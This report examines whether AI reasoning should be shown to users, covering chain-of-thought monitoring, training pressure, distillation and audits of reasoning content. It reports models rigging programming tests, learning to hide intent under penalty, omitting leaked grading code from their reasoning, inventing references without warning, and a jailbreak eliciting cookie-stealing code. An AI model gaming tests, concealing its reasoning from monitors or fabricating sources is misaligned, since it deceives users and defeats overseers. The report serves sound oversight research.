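# Should users see an AI model's raw reasoning? Harms, transparency and the effect on training

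## What raw reasoning is and who can see it

A reasoning model is a large language model, the kind of program behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, that writes intermediate text before it gives its answer. Researchers call this text the model's chain of thought, and "raw reasoning" means the same text before anyone has edited it. It is often far longer than the answer. According to *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's guide for programmers, one problem may take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI has kept the raw text from its users since its first reasoning model in 2024. Anthropic showed it for a time and then stopped. People who download a model and run it themselves can usually read all of it. The dispute over who should see this text is partly about harm to readers and partly about how developers train the models.

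### From prompt to answer

The model takes the user's question, or prompt, and produces text one token at a time, computing each token from everything before it. It writes the reasoning first and the answer after. The programmer Ronacher (2026) explains in *What Is Reasoning* that the reasoning is ordinary text between special markers, and that software detects the markers and routes this text into a separate stream. This separation allows a company to show the answer and withhold the reasoning.

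Models use their written reasoning to reach answers, at least on hard problems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, explains why. In the standard design of language model, information moves only forward through the network's layers as the model generates each token, so any sufficiently long series of dependent reasoning steps has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. On an easy question, the model may write out reasoning it doesn't need, and that text may have little to do with how it reached the answer.

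Developers teach models the habit through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a grader (a simple check against a known answer, or another language model) scores the results, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to high scores. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how the o1 model learned in this way to correct mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and drop an approach that was failing. On a difficult American school mathematics exam, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training.

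In the purest version of the method, the score depends only on the final result. Korbak and colleagues write that nobody supervises the reasoning directly; training shapes it through its contribution to a rewarded answer. Training therefore doesn't penalize the model for a rude remark in its reasoning, or for a mistake it corrects before answering. This differs from the older technique of telling a chatbot to "think step by step". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) notes that text obtained that way had to meet the same demands to be helpful and harmless as anything else the chatbot wrote.

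### One exchange, four displays

Take an invented case. A user writes that they cleaned the toilet, poured bleach in afterwards, and now the room smells and their eyes sting. Before answering, the model writes:

> Toilet cleaner, then bleach on top, smell, stinging eyes. Bleach with cleaner gives chloramine. No wait, that's ammonia. Toilet cleaner is mostly acid, so chlorine. Who does this, it says not to on the bottle. How bad? Depends on amounts. [Ten lines on how much gas different quantities would give off in a closed room.] Flush it? That gets rid of it. But then they have to go back in. No. Out first, door shut, fresh air. Poison control. Maybe ask which cleaner it was

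The answer then tells the user to leave the bathroom, shut the door, get into fresh air and call poison control, or an emergency number if anyone has trouble breathing.

With a raw display the user can read every word of this. Anthropic offered something close to it in February 2025, when it made the reasoning of its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model visible, according to its *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025). Where the reasoning touched on subjects such as weapons, cyber attacks or child safety and the potential for harm was high, Anthropic encrypted that part, and the user saw a notice that the rest was unavailable. This is a second kind of display, raw text with passages removed. In the bathroom case, the ten lines about gas might be hidden, while the slip about chloramine and the jibe about the bottle would stay. Amazon, which resells access to Claude, suggests in AWS's *Thinking encryption*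 that companies tell their customers about such gaps and add that they don't reduce the quality of the responses. That is plausible, since the model can still use the hidden passage in its answer. Encryption of this kind is a display filter, a step that comes after the model has written its reasoning and changes only what the user sees.

A summary is a more thorough display filter. For the same exchange, it might state that the user has probably mixed bleach with an acidic cleaner, that this releases chlorine, and that they should leave the room first. This would be accurate and calmer than the raw reasoning, but it would omit the slip and any sign that the model never settled which cleaner it was. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that summarising can remove hedging and backtracking, and can add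 coherence that the original lacked. The concern is reasonable, but they did not test it. An example in OpenAI's guide gives some idea of what readers see. Asked for the capital of France, the model answers in six words. The accompanying summary is more than seventy words long, and mentions wanting to add a hint of the city's charm and then deciding to avoid "extra fluff".

The large American companies now show general users at most a summary of a model's reasoning. *Thinking*, Anthropic's current guide for programmers, states that no display setting shows the raw text and that a different model writes the summary, which the reasoning model never receives. Google also stopped showing the raw text from its Gemini models, and VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* collected programmers' complaints about the change.

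The remaining option is to show no reasoning at all. Anthropic's API does this by default for the newest Claude models, though customers still pay for the reasoning tokens. OpenAI's API returns a summary only on request. Programmers who keep the default settings therefore get no readable reasoning from either company, and neither do the people who use their applications.

Whoever runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, decides whether users see its raw reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, which covers the company's open-weight gpt-oss models, advises operators not to show the raw text to end users because it may contain harmful material or reveal the operator's private instructions.

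### Two audiences

Developers also use software to read raw reasoning. Korbak and colleagues define a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning, along with other relevant information, and flags whatever looks suspicious or harmful. The bathroom user wants to know whether the advice is sound, while developers use a monitor to catch a plan to deceive the user or cheat at the task.

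In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers used GPT-4o to monitor a reasoning model while it trained on programming tasks that required it to make a set of software tests pass. The model sometimes rigged the tests, and it often wrote beforehand that it would ("Let's hack"). A monitor that could read the reasoning caught far more of this than one that could see only the model's actions. By October 2026, the practice had grown into a system with several layers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes lightweight detectors that screen a model's internal activity, an AI reviewer that reads its recent reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent that follows up on whatever the reviewer flags. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now monitors its most advanced models across most internal and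 external deployments.

A developer can hide the raw reasoning from users and still let a monitor read it. In the 2025 work, OpenAI proposed leaving the reasoning unrestricted for monitoring and, if users are to see something, having a separate model summarise or clean it for them. The proposal is sound, but it leaves outsiders dependent on what the developer reports. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, observe that nobody can reproduce a developer's measurements of its models' reasoning without the reasoning itself. They want companies to give raw access to vetted evaluators, governments and accredited researchers, and cite a pilot in which developers gave it to the evaluation group METR. Developers can therefore let outsiders examine the reasoning without showing it to the public.

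### Faithfulness, monitorability and training pressure

Neither audience gains much if the text misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Reasoning is faithful to the extent that it states the factors that produced the answer. In the invented case, the reasoning would be unfaithful if the word "bleach" alone had triggered the advice to leave the room and the chemistry had played no part, even though the chemistry is correct. Davies and Bearman describe this pattern, in which the model justifies an answer it has already settled on, and two others. The model may need to write the text in order to compute, without the words reflecting what it computes, or it may encode information in word choices that look innocent to a reader. When Anthropic made Claude's raw reasoning visible in 2025, it acknowledged that its results suggested models very often base their decisions on factors that the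 reasoning leaves out.

Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning. OpenAI's 2025 study treats it as depending on how capable the monitor is as well as on what the model writes. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides the model's contribution into legibility, whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, whether the text contains all the reasoning that the answer required. Reasoning can be monitorable without being faithful, since a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easy to catch even if the rest of its reasoning is a poor record of its internal process.

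Access to a model's reasoning does not guarantee that a reader can use it. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models some analyses of security flaws in computer code, written by an open-weight model called DeepSeek-14B. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a correct reference answer, and classified each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. It matched the human verdict in 42% of cases, while always guessing the most common verdict would have scored 53%. People judged 34 analyses by DeepSeek-14B and two other models incorrect, and the jury rejected only 4 of them. The test was small (59 cases for DeepSeek-14B) and the jurors were not the strongest models now available, so these figures should not be applied to current monitors.

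Monitorability also varies from one model to the next. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, compared with earlier models. They also report that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, although its reasoning remains legible.

Training pressure on reasoning is any reward or penalty in training that makes some kinds of reasoning text more likely than others. Suppose the bathroom user complains about the jibe. The developer can filter the display, which leaves the model unchanged, or penalise such remarks in training, which is direct pressure. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that a model scored on its reasoning may learn to write misleading reasoning that satisfies the grader, for instance by leaving out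 incriminating thoughts while misbehaving as before. OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026 therefore say that automated graders should not see the reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Even if the developer takes the seemingly safer option of rewarding courteous answers without ever scoring the reasoning, the reasoning may become more courteous too, because the same parameters produce both texts. This effect, in which training that scores only the final answer changes the reasoning, is called spillover. Korbak and colleagues describe another way that training can influence the reasoning. If the people who rate a model's answers can see its reasoning, their reactions to it may influence the ratings, and a grader built from those ratings passes the preference on.

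They also argue that letting the public read raw reasoning gives the developer legal and reputational motives to train it to "look safe", which could make it useless for monitoring. For this reason they decline to recommend either showing or hiding it. On their argument, a display filter might even protect the reasoning, because a company that can hide an embarrassing line has less reason to train it away, though whether companies actually behave this way is a separate question.

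### Four complaints

People who object to raw reasoning may have different faults in mind, and the invented exchange has all of them. The sentence about chloramine is false. The idea of flushing the toilet is unfinished. The model drops it two sentences later, but a frightened reader might act on it before reading that far. The remark about the bottle is mildly hostile and could upset someone who is already in trouble. The ten lines on gas contain dangerous information.

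Developers tend to group these problems together in their warnings. Anthropic cautioned in 2025 that users would find "incorrect, misleading, or half-baked thoughts", which covers both falsehood and incompleteness, and added in the same passage that the reasoning would sound more detached than Claude's usual prose. But these problems need different remedies. Labelling the text as rough working may help with an unfinished idea but not with an insult, and a summariser can remove the insult yet repeat a false claim more confidently. Reasoning can also be false in two ways, since it can be wrong about its subject, such as chlorine, or about how the model reached its answer, and only the second is a failure of faithfulness.

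Dangerous information is a separate issue, because the reader may want it and the harm may fall on someone else. Developers already restrict it in answers, and almost the same reasons apply to restricting it in the reasoning. This report is about false, unfinished and hostile reasoning. It asks whether such reasoning harms readers enough to justify filtering the display, and whether filtering only the display leaves the training of the reasoning unaffected.

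## What developers say about showing and hiding reasoning

Most warnings about raw reasoning come from the companies that build the models. Their documents are good evidence of which reasons they were willing to give in public, and when. The documents also describe training that outsiders can rarely inspect, but a stated policy doesn't prove that a company followed it. OpenAI, for example, has disclosed that it accidentally graded its models' reasoning during training. A launch post is almost no evidence of whether, or how often, raw reasoning harms readers. It also can't show which of several reasons was decisive, because companies have an incentive to stress the most respectable one. The documents contain a few admissions that reflect badly on the companies, and these deserve more trust.

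### OpenAI's argument for hiding it

OpenAI gave its reasons in September 2024, in a short passage of the post that launched its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Laid out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a model's reasoning is faithful and legible, OpenAI can monitor it, for example for signs that the model is manipulating the user.
2. Monitoring works only if the model is free to express its thoughts in unaltered form.
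3. So OpenAI can't train the reasoning to comply with its policies or to suit users' preferences.
4. Reasoning left alone in this way may be "unaligned".
5. OpenAI doesn't want users to see unaligned reasoning.
6. So it doesn't show them the raw text.

OpenAI leaves step 4 unstated, but the argument needs it. Steps 1 to 3 are about training and would hold even if OpenAI published all of the raw reasoning. The case for hiding it depends on step 5, for which OpenAI offers no argument. It doesn't describe the unaligned text or explain whom it would hurt. "Unaligned" is also ambiguous. In AI safety, an unaligned system usually means one with aims its makers didn't intend, but OpenAI probably meant text that would break the content rules it applies to answers. The difference matters because users have some reason to want protection from abusive text, but a much stronger reason to want to know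 if a model is working against them.

Step 2 was a prediction, and OpenAI's post cites no experiment to support it. OpenAI published evidence for it in March 2025, reporting that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught the model to hide its intent.

Another claim in the launch post seems to conflict with step 3. OpenAI reports good results from "integrating our policies for model behavior into the chain of thought", by which it means teaching the model the safety rules and how to reason about them in context. On a set of difficult prompts, including attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, o1-preview responded safely 93% of the time, against 71% for the older GPT-4o. This raises the question of how the policies got into the reasoning if OpenAI trained no policy compliance onto it. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI taught the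 model to consult its rules but never penalised it for a thought that broke one. Even then, the training shaped how the model reasons about the rules, so its reasoning is not quite the unaltered expression that step 2 calls for.

OpenAI also gave reasons other than safety. It said it had weighed "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring". It acknowledged that hiding the text had disadvantages, without naming them, and said it tried to partly make up for them by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas in its answer. In the same post, it printed o1-preview's chains of thought on several sample problems, so it was willing to publish this kind of text when it had picked the examples.

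In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, written on launch day, the programmer Willison (2024) interpreted OpenAI's phrase "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other developers from training their models on the reasoning. OpenAI's chief product officer later said much the same.

### Anthropic's argument for showing it

Five months later, Anthropic launched a reasoning model and showed everyone its unedited reasoning, which the company also considered rough. Its launch post gave three reasons. The first was that users who could watch Claude think would find it easier to understand and check the answers, and might get better ones. The second was that Anthropic's safety researchers had already used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answers to spot possible deception. The third was that the reasoning is interesting. Staff trained in mathematics and physics had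 found Claude's way of working through hard problems eerily like their own.

In its technical report, the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, Anthropic said it hoped that people who read the reasoning would write better prompts and send feedback on particular steps. It also hoped that outside researchers would use the text to study why long reasoning improves answers and how faithful the reasoning is.

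The card's case for trust is weaker. Anthropic writes that users "generally trust outputs more" when they can see the chain of thought, but cites no study. It also says it wants to foster "appropriate levels of trust", which is a different goal. More trust is a benefit only if the reasoning helps people tell good answers from bad ones. Anthropic wrote in the launch post that it couldn't base strong safety claims on monitoring the reasoning, because of the gaps it had found in the reasoning's faithfulness. Users who trust an answer more because they can see the reasoning may therefore be making a mistake.

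The launch post also explains the half-baked thoughts that Anthropic warned of and the detached tone. Anthropic wanted to give the model "maximum leeway" to think whatever it needed to on the way to an answer, so it left the reasoning out of its standard character training, which shapes how Claude comes across in conversation. It expected many users to find the unpolished text useful and others to find it frustrating, but nothing in the post suggests that it expected ordinary roughness to harm anyone. It treated dangerous content as a separate problem and encrypted it.

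The card's own example has none of this roughness. Asked for the chance of rolling at least one six with three dice, Claude calculates the chance of rolling no sixes (125/216), subtracts it from one and gets 91/216, or about 42%. The answer underneath repeats the same steps in almost the same words. The example fairly shows what visible reasoning can do for a reader, but the problem is easy, so it doesn't show what users would see on harder problems.

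Anthropic had two further worries. Malicious users might study the visible reasoning to get round the model's safeguards. Models might also learn during training that their thoughts would be displayed, and then think in less predictable ways or deliberately hide some thoughts. Anthropic called this second worry much more speculative. If it happened, displaying the reasoning would change how models think even if the developer never decided to clean up the text or penalised anything in it.

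Later research gives some reassurance. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning models it tested struggled to control their chains of thought, even when told that someone was monitoring them. Larger models were better at it, while longer reasoning and additional training after the initial stage made it harder. But OpenAI tested whether models could disguise their reasoning when instructed to, whereas Anthropic's concern was that they might learn to do so over a long training run. The result also predates GPT-6 Astra, which is harder to monitor.

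Anthropic called the visible reasoning a "research preview" and reserved the right to change its approach, which it did with its next generation of models, Claude 4.

### The warning that came with gpt-oss

OpenAI could not hide the reasoning of its open-weight gpt-oss models, which it released in August 2025. It could have penalised rude or rule-breaking thoughts in training until the text was fit for the public. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that OpenAI chose not to put "any direct optimization pressure" on the reasoning of either model. The company cited its March 2025 finding and the position paper by Korbak and colleagues. It hoped that operators would build their own monitors and that researchers would study the text.

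OpenAI warned that because the reasoning is unrestricted, it can contain "hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect OpenAI’s standard safety policies", and that operators should filter, moderate or summarise it before users see it. In its guide for operators, OpenAI recommends doing what it does in ChatGPT, where a second model summarises the reasoning and blocks harmful content.

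"Hallucinated" is an odd word here. In this field, a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a wrong date, whereas an insult is a breach of safety policy. Grouping the two makes it look as though OpenAI's restraint in training explains both, but it explains only the policy breaches well. OpenAI declined to restrict "bad thoughts". Restricting them might have made the reasoning politer, but there is no obvious reason why it would have made the reasoning more accurate.

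The same card shows that false statements also appear in the final answers, which OpenAI did train to be fit for users. On SimpleQA, a test of about four thousand short factual questions, gpt-oss-120b answered wrongly 78% of the time without web access. The questions are hard and the model is small by current standards, so the figure is a poor guide to everyday use. Still, if the risk of falsehood were enough reason to hide text from users, it would be a reason to hide the answers too. The passage on reasoning gives no comparable figure for how often the reasoning is false or breaks policy.

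OpenAI's wording also leaves room for spillover. It rules out only "direct" pressure, and OpenAI did train the gpt-oss models to refuse harmful requests.

### What the roughness pays for

In all of these documents, the companies accept rough reasoning as a result of leaving it untrained, but they leave it untrained for different reasons. OpenAI wants reasoning that it can monitor. Anthropic, in 2025, mainly wanted better answers. It left the reasoning alone so that Claude could try out whatever thoughts a problem required, and it expressed doubts about monitoring. If someone found that a little politeness training did not harm Claude's problem-solving, Anthropic's stated reason for leaving the reasoning untrained would no longer apply, but OpenAI's would.

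The promises also differ in scope. OpenAI's 2024 statement broadly rules out training on "any policy compliance or user preferences". Anthropic's covers only its standard character training and doesn't mention other kinds. Neither company wrote that the reasoning is entirely untrained.

Leaving a model's reasoning untrained doesn't settle whether to show it to users. OpenAI and Anthropic started from much the same premise, that they had deliberately left the reasoning rough, but OpenAI hid it and Anthropic showed it. They judged readers differently, and neither company published evidence about readers when it made that judgement. Anthropic asserted that seeing the reasoning would make people trust the answers more, while OpenAI mentioned user experience without elaborating.

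OpenAI's view has some support from people with nothing to gain by it. Ronacher, the programmer who explained how software separates reasoning from answers, regrets that companies hide the reasoning. But he finds that open-weight models' reasoning can be long and confusing, and calls this "probably a good reason" to separate it from what users normally see. That is a good reason to hide the text behind a button, but not to withhold it from users who press the button.

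### Protection from copying

The commercial motive for hiding reasoning is to make it harder for rivals to use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but a rival can do the same without permission. Raw reasoning is attractive for this purpose because it records how the stronger model worked towards its answer as well as the answer.

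In a public question session in early 2025, OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, wrote that "showing all chain of thought leads to competitive distillation", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025). He gave copying as the obstacle and did not mention harm to readers. He added that OpenAI knew people wanted to see the reasoning and would look for a balance. Days later, the company began to show more detailed summaries of its o3-mini model's reasoning. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model first reviews the raw text and removes anything unsafe, then simplifies complex ideas, and that this extra step also lets people read the result in their own language.

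By 2026 the companies were saying this much more forcefully. In February OpenAI warned a US House committee that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American models and had found new ways to disguise it, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). The same month Google, which had stopped showing Gemini's raw reasoning in 2025, described attempts to force the model to write out its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary.

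Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the fullest account. Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek made over 150,000 of them, and sometimes asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step, which produced training material in bulk. Moonshot made 3.4 million, and later in its campaign tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. MiniMax made over 13 million, aimed at programming and software tool use, and Anthropic lists no attempt to extract Claude's reasoning in that campaign.

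Hiding the raw reasoning probably slows copying, but nothing Anthropic has published shows by how much. Roughly four fifths of the copying that Anthropic found targeted what Claude does, which hiding the reasoning can't protect. DeepSeek's technique also shows that a rival can get a substitute for hidden reasoning just by asking for one. But laboratories that could have trained on millions of ordinary answers still reconstructed the reasoning, so they presumably thought it was worth having, and a reconstruction made after the fact may well be worse than the original.

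Anthropic also presents copying as a safety problem. It argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread to foreign militaries and intelligence services, or to anyone if the copier releases the model openly. The argument is serious, and it is also convenient for a company whose products are being copied. It doesn't address whether half-baked thoughts mislead users.

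### How much weight the safety reason can bear

OpenAI's commercial motive doesn't refute its argument about unaligned text. But the company would probably have hidden the text for commercial reasons alone, so its decision to hide it is weak evidence that the text is harmful. Cases in which commercial interest and concern about harm would lead to different decisions are more informative.

OpenAI's gpt-oss warning advises operators to filter the reasoning they show users. This doesn't stop rivals from copying it, because they can download the model and collect as much of its reasoning as they like. OpenAI therefore seems to care about what ordinary users read, apart from any concern about copying. Part of its motive may be to protect its own reputation, since the models carry its name.

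OpenAI's treatment of programmers, however, points to copying as a reason for hiding raw reasoning. OpenAI lets anyone who builds an application on gpt-oss have the raw reasoning, with a warning not to pass it on unfiltered. Yet its guide says that the models OpenAI runs itself won't offer raw reasoning "for the time being". The risk of copying can explain this difference, but harm to end users can't, because programmers who build on those models could follow the same warning. Safety also doesn't explain why o3-mini users see only a summary of the reasoning that remains after a filter has removed the unsafe passages. OpenAI said it simplified that reasoning for clarity, but Weil had already given copying as another reason.

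Anthropic's change of course fits this pattern. When it replaced Claude's raw reasoning with summaries, Anthropic explained in *Extended thinking*, its guide for programmers at the time, that summaries kept the benefits of the reasoning "while preventing misuse". The guide didn't mention readers whom the raw text had confused or upset. "Misuse" could mean getting round safeguards, which is how the 2025 system card uses the word, or distillation, or both. The current guide still uses the phrase without defining it. Anthropic now goes further than filtering the display, and warns that several recent Claude models may refuse a request to set out their internal reasoning in the answer, under a category named "reasoning_extraction".

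Some customers could get around the restriction, at least for a time. As of January 2026, AWS's *Extended thinking* told customers who wanted the full reasoning of Claude 4 models to contact their account team. An account team can find out who a customer is, which helps prevent copying and other misuse but doesn't make the reasoning any less rude or unfinished.

Developers' reasons for hiding raw reasoning seem to depend on the audience. Concern for readers could justify filtering what the general public sees if raw reasoning harms people, but whether it does is a question for other kinds of evidence. This concern can't justify hiding the text from programmers and researchers who know what they are getting, so the case for hiding it from them rests mainly on preventing copying and misuse.

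The companies' statements about training are more credible than their statements about display, because the statements about training don't obviously serve a commercial interest. A company that hides its models' reasoning loses little by leaving it unpolished. But OpenAI released gpt-oss under its own name, with reasoning that anyone could read and quote. Training that reasoning to look respectable would have spared the company some embarrassment, and OpenAI says it chose not to.

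## Audits of what raw reasoning contains

The developers' warnings list faults that raw reasoning may have, but not how often they occur. Measuring that requires collecting a large sample of reasoning, defining what counts as bad and applying the definition consistently. Anthropic did this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and published the results in the system card that also explained why it was showing users the model's reasoning.

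### Anthropic's count

Anthropic randomly picked 9,833 prompts from a collection that was partly written by people and partly machine-generated. It then used an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as a prompted classifier, meaning that the model read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning on each prompt with instructions describing what to look for. Anthropic published only percentages, but they are precise enough to work out the counts. Some conversations appear in more than one row.

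| What the classifier looked for | Share | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Deception, any kind | 0.37% | 36 |
| Knowingly presenting invented or wrong information | 0.31% | 30 |
| Deliberately omitting something the user would want to know | 0.08% | 8 |
| Seeking the user's approval at the expense of a good answer | 0.01% | 1 |
| Harmful reasoning, any kind | 0.04% | 4 |
| Espousing harmful views | 0.02% | 2 |
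| Justifying an output it knew to be harmful | 0.04% | 4 |
| Distress (strong sadness, harsh self-criticism, serious frustration) | 0% | 0 |

Many of these cases are milder than their labels. About 40% of the deception flags came from role-play, where the user had set up a scenario that called for some dishonesty. All four flags for harmful reasoning apparently came from role-play too. Without the role-play, roughly 22 cases of deception remain, or about one conversation in 450.

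In one case, a user asked for a scientific paper on sugar and the human body, with references. Claude wrote in its reasoning that it would "invent credible scientific references", and noted that a real report should use real sources. The finished paper cited more than 20 works, many of which don't exist, with no warning to the user. In most of the other cases, Claude admitted uncertainty in its reasoning but left it out of the answer. When asked for the episodes in the third season of the television series *See*, it reasoned that it didn't have the titles and should say so. It then listed eight titles, all correct, without expressing any doubt.

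In the sugar case, the fault is in the answer, and the reasoning reveals it. A student who saw only the paper might hand it in, but one who also read the reasoning would know not to trust the references. The *See* case is less clear, because the reasoning understated what the model knew and might have led a reader to doubt a correct list. But in both cases the reasoning gave the user a reason to check the answer. Most of what Anthropic counted as deception therefore supports showing users the reasoning.

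### What a count of zero can rule out

If the 9,833 conversations are a random sample, finding no distress in them rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 3,300. At that rate, a sample of this size would contain no cases about 5% of the time. A service that handles a million conversations a day could therefore still produce about 300 cases daily. The figure for harmful reasoning is also imprecise, because four cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.01% and 0.1%.

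These calculations assume that the classifier catches every real case of distress. If it catches only half, the limit rises to about 1 in 1,600. Anthropic tested its classifiers on a small set of deliberately difficult examples and found them 95% accurate on average. That figure combines missed cases with false alarms, so it doesn't measure how many cases the classifiers would miss. Staff also read the flagged conversations, which helps identify false alarms, but Anthropic reports no similar check on conversations the classifier did not flag.

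The choice of prompts matters more, because the sample didn't come from live use and missed at least one behaviour described in the system card. During training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated on programming tasks by writing code that returned the exact values a test expected. Anthropic first noticed some of this by monitoring reasoning in much the same way. But the behaviour didn't appear in any of the 9,833 conversations, because it mostly occurs after repeated failures on a long programming task. The sample may well have missed frustration for the same reason, since a request such as an essay on sugar is unlikely to provoke it.

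Anthropic was also looking mainly for signs of misalignment and distress. The classifier's instructions covered lies but not honest mistakes, and annoyance with the task but not rudeness to the user. In the invented example, the classifier would probably not have flagged the jibe at the bathroom user ("Who does this"), the slip about chloramine or the idea of flushing the toilet. So users' reports of rude reasoning are compatible with Anthropic's results. The audit is decent evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning seldom contained plots against its users on ordinary prompts, but it doesn't measure the errors and half-baked thoughts that Anthropic warned about at launch.

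### Dangerous content in reasoning and in answers

Anthropic separately tested malicious and borderline requests, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. It found that content violating its policies appeared less often in the reasoning than in the final answers, and that turning the reasoning on made little difference to how often the answers broke policy. It published no rates for this comparison.

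The system card includes an example of the reasoning going wrong, in which a jailbreak prompt asks for code that steals the login cookies of a website's visitors. In its reasoning, Claude first recognises that the request concerns a type of attack, then decides that it is "a legitimate educational topic" and writes the full code before starting its answer. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for detecting harmful behaviour in reasoning, describes this as a common pattern. Under a jailbreak, a model may suppress its first inclination to refuse, justify helping, and then break the task into steps.

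Researchers have found reasoning in open-weight models that was less safe than the answer that followed it. *TRACE* (2026), another safety benchmark, tested four small models on each prompt. Two were the ordinary releases of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with their safety training intact. The other two were "abliterated" versions of the same models, altered to stop them from refusing requests.

When the researchers asked Qwen3-8B how to evade drug detection, it set out detailed methods in its reasoning and then refused in its answer. The altered version gave instructions in both. A user of the ordinary Qwen3-8B would therefore get the methods only if the raw reasoning were shown. A single example doesn't establish how often this happens.

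Unsafe reasoning is also hard to count. *ReasoningShield* (2025) reports that existing moderation tools, which developers built to screen answers, struggled with reasoning because it is much longer and full of trial and error. If a classifier misses unsafe passages, the reasoning will look safer than it is. The count also depends on how unsafe reasoning is defined. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) describes reasoning in which the model considers a potentially unsafe reading of a request and then moves to a safe response. A single score for the whole text may miss the unsafe passage, while a rule that fails any text containing one will penalise longer texts because they have more room for one. Developers also test reasoning summaries for disallowed content, but those results describe the filtered text, not the raw reasoning.

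These tests used prompts chosen to test safety, so they don't measure how often an ordinary user, such as someone asking about a tax form, would come across something dangerous. The results support filters aimed at particular subjects, such as the encryption that Anthropic used in 2025, but not hiding all reasoning from everyone.

### Wrong steps

Very few audits count plain mistakes, although mistakes are the first fault Anthropic named in its launch warning. *Beyond Safe Answers* includes one such count, as a side result of an experiment on safety training. GPT-4o judged a model's reasoning on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and found every step correct in 59.8% of cases. After the safety training, that share rose to 69.0%.

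The two-in-five figure is a harsh measure because it counts a wrong step even when the model notices and corrects it, as developers want reasoning models to do. The experiment doesn't report how often errors remain uncorrected at the end of the reasoning, which would be more useful to readers. The judge, GPT-4o, may also have been unreliable. It found that the final answer followed consistently from the reasoning in only 52.8% of cases before the safety training, which seems low for mathematics, where the answer is usually the last line of the working. The result shows that anyone who reads raw reasoning will regularly encounter wrong steps, but not whether readers believe them.

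### Reasoning that misstates its own causes

Reasoning can be correct about its subject and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Readers can't check this from the text alone, because they would have to compare it with what actually caused the answer. Researchers therefore supply a cause themselves.

According to the system card, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet multiple-choice questions twice, once as written and once with a hint pointing to a particular answer. It kept only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. Since nothing else in the prompt had changed, the hint presumably caused the switch. The faithfulness score is the share of these cases in which the reasoning cites the hint. If a hint changes the model's answer on 40 questions and the reasoning cites it on 12 of them, the score is 12/40, or 0.30.

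Anthropic used six kinds of hint with questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which contains harder science questions.

| Hint | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| A person suggests the answer | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| The model gave this answer earlier in the conversation | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| A visual pattern marks the right answers in worked examples | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Data attached to the question contains the answer | 0.20 | 0.06 |
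| The prompt includes grading code that reveals the answer | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The prompt offers an answer obtained through unauthorised access | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The averages cover a wide range of results. Claude usually mentioned a hint that came from a person, such as a Stanford professor, but never mentioned the grading code. The second result is more worrying for developers, because using leaked grading code is a form of cheating that a monitor ought to catch. Anthropic added that a low score means the reasoning leaves out something that affected the answer, not that the model is deceptive.

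In a separate study, Anthropic ran the same kind of test on DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. R1 mentioned the hint 39% of the time on average, compared with 25% for Claude. But for the more concerning hints, such as the one about unauthorised access, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. Both models left out hints more often when the question was harder. Unfaithful reasoning was also substantially longer on average than faithful reasoning, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions, and length isn't a sign of candour.

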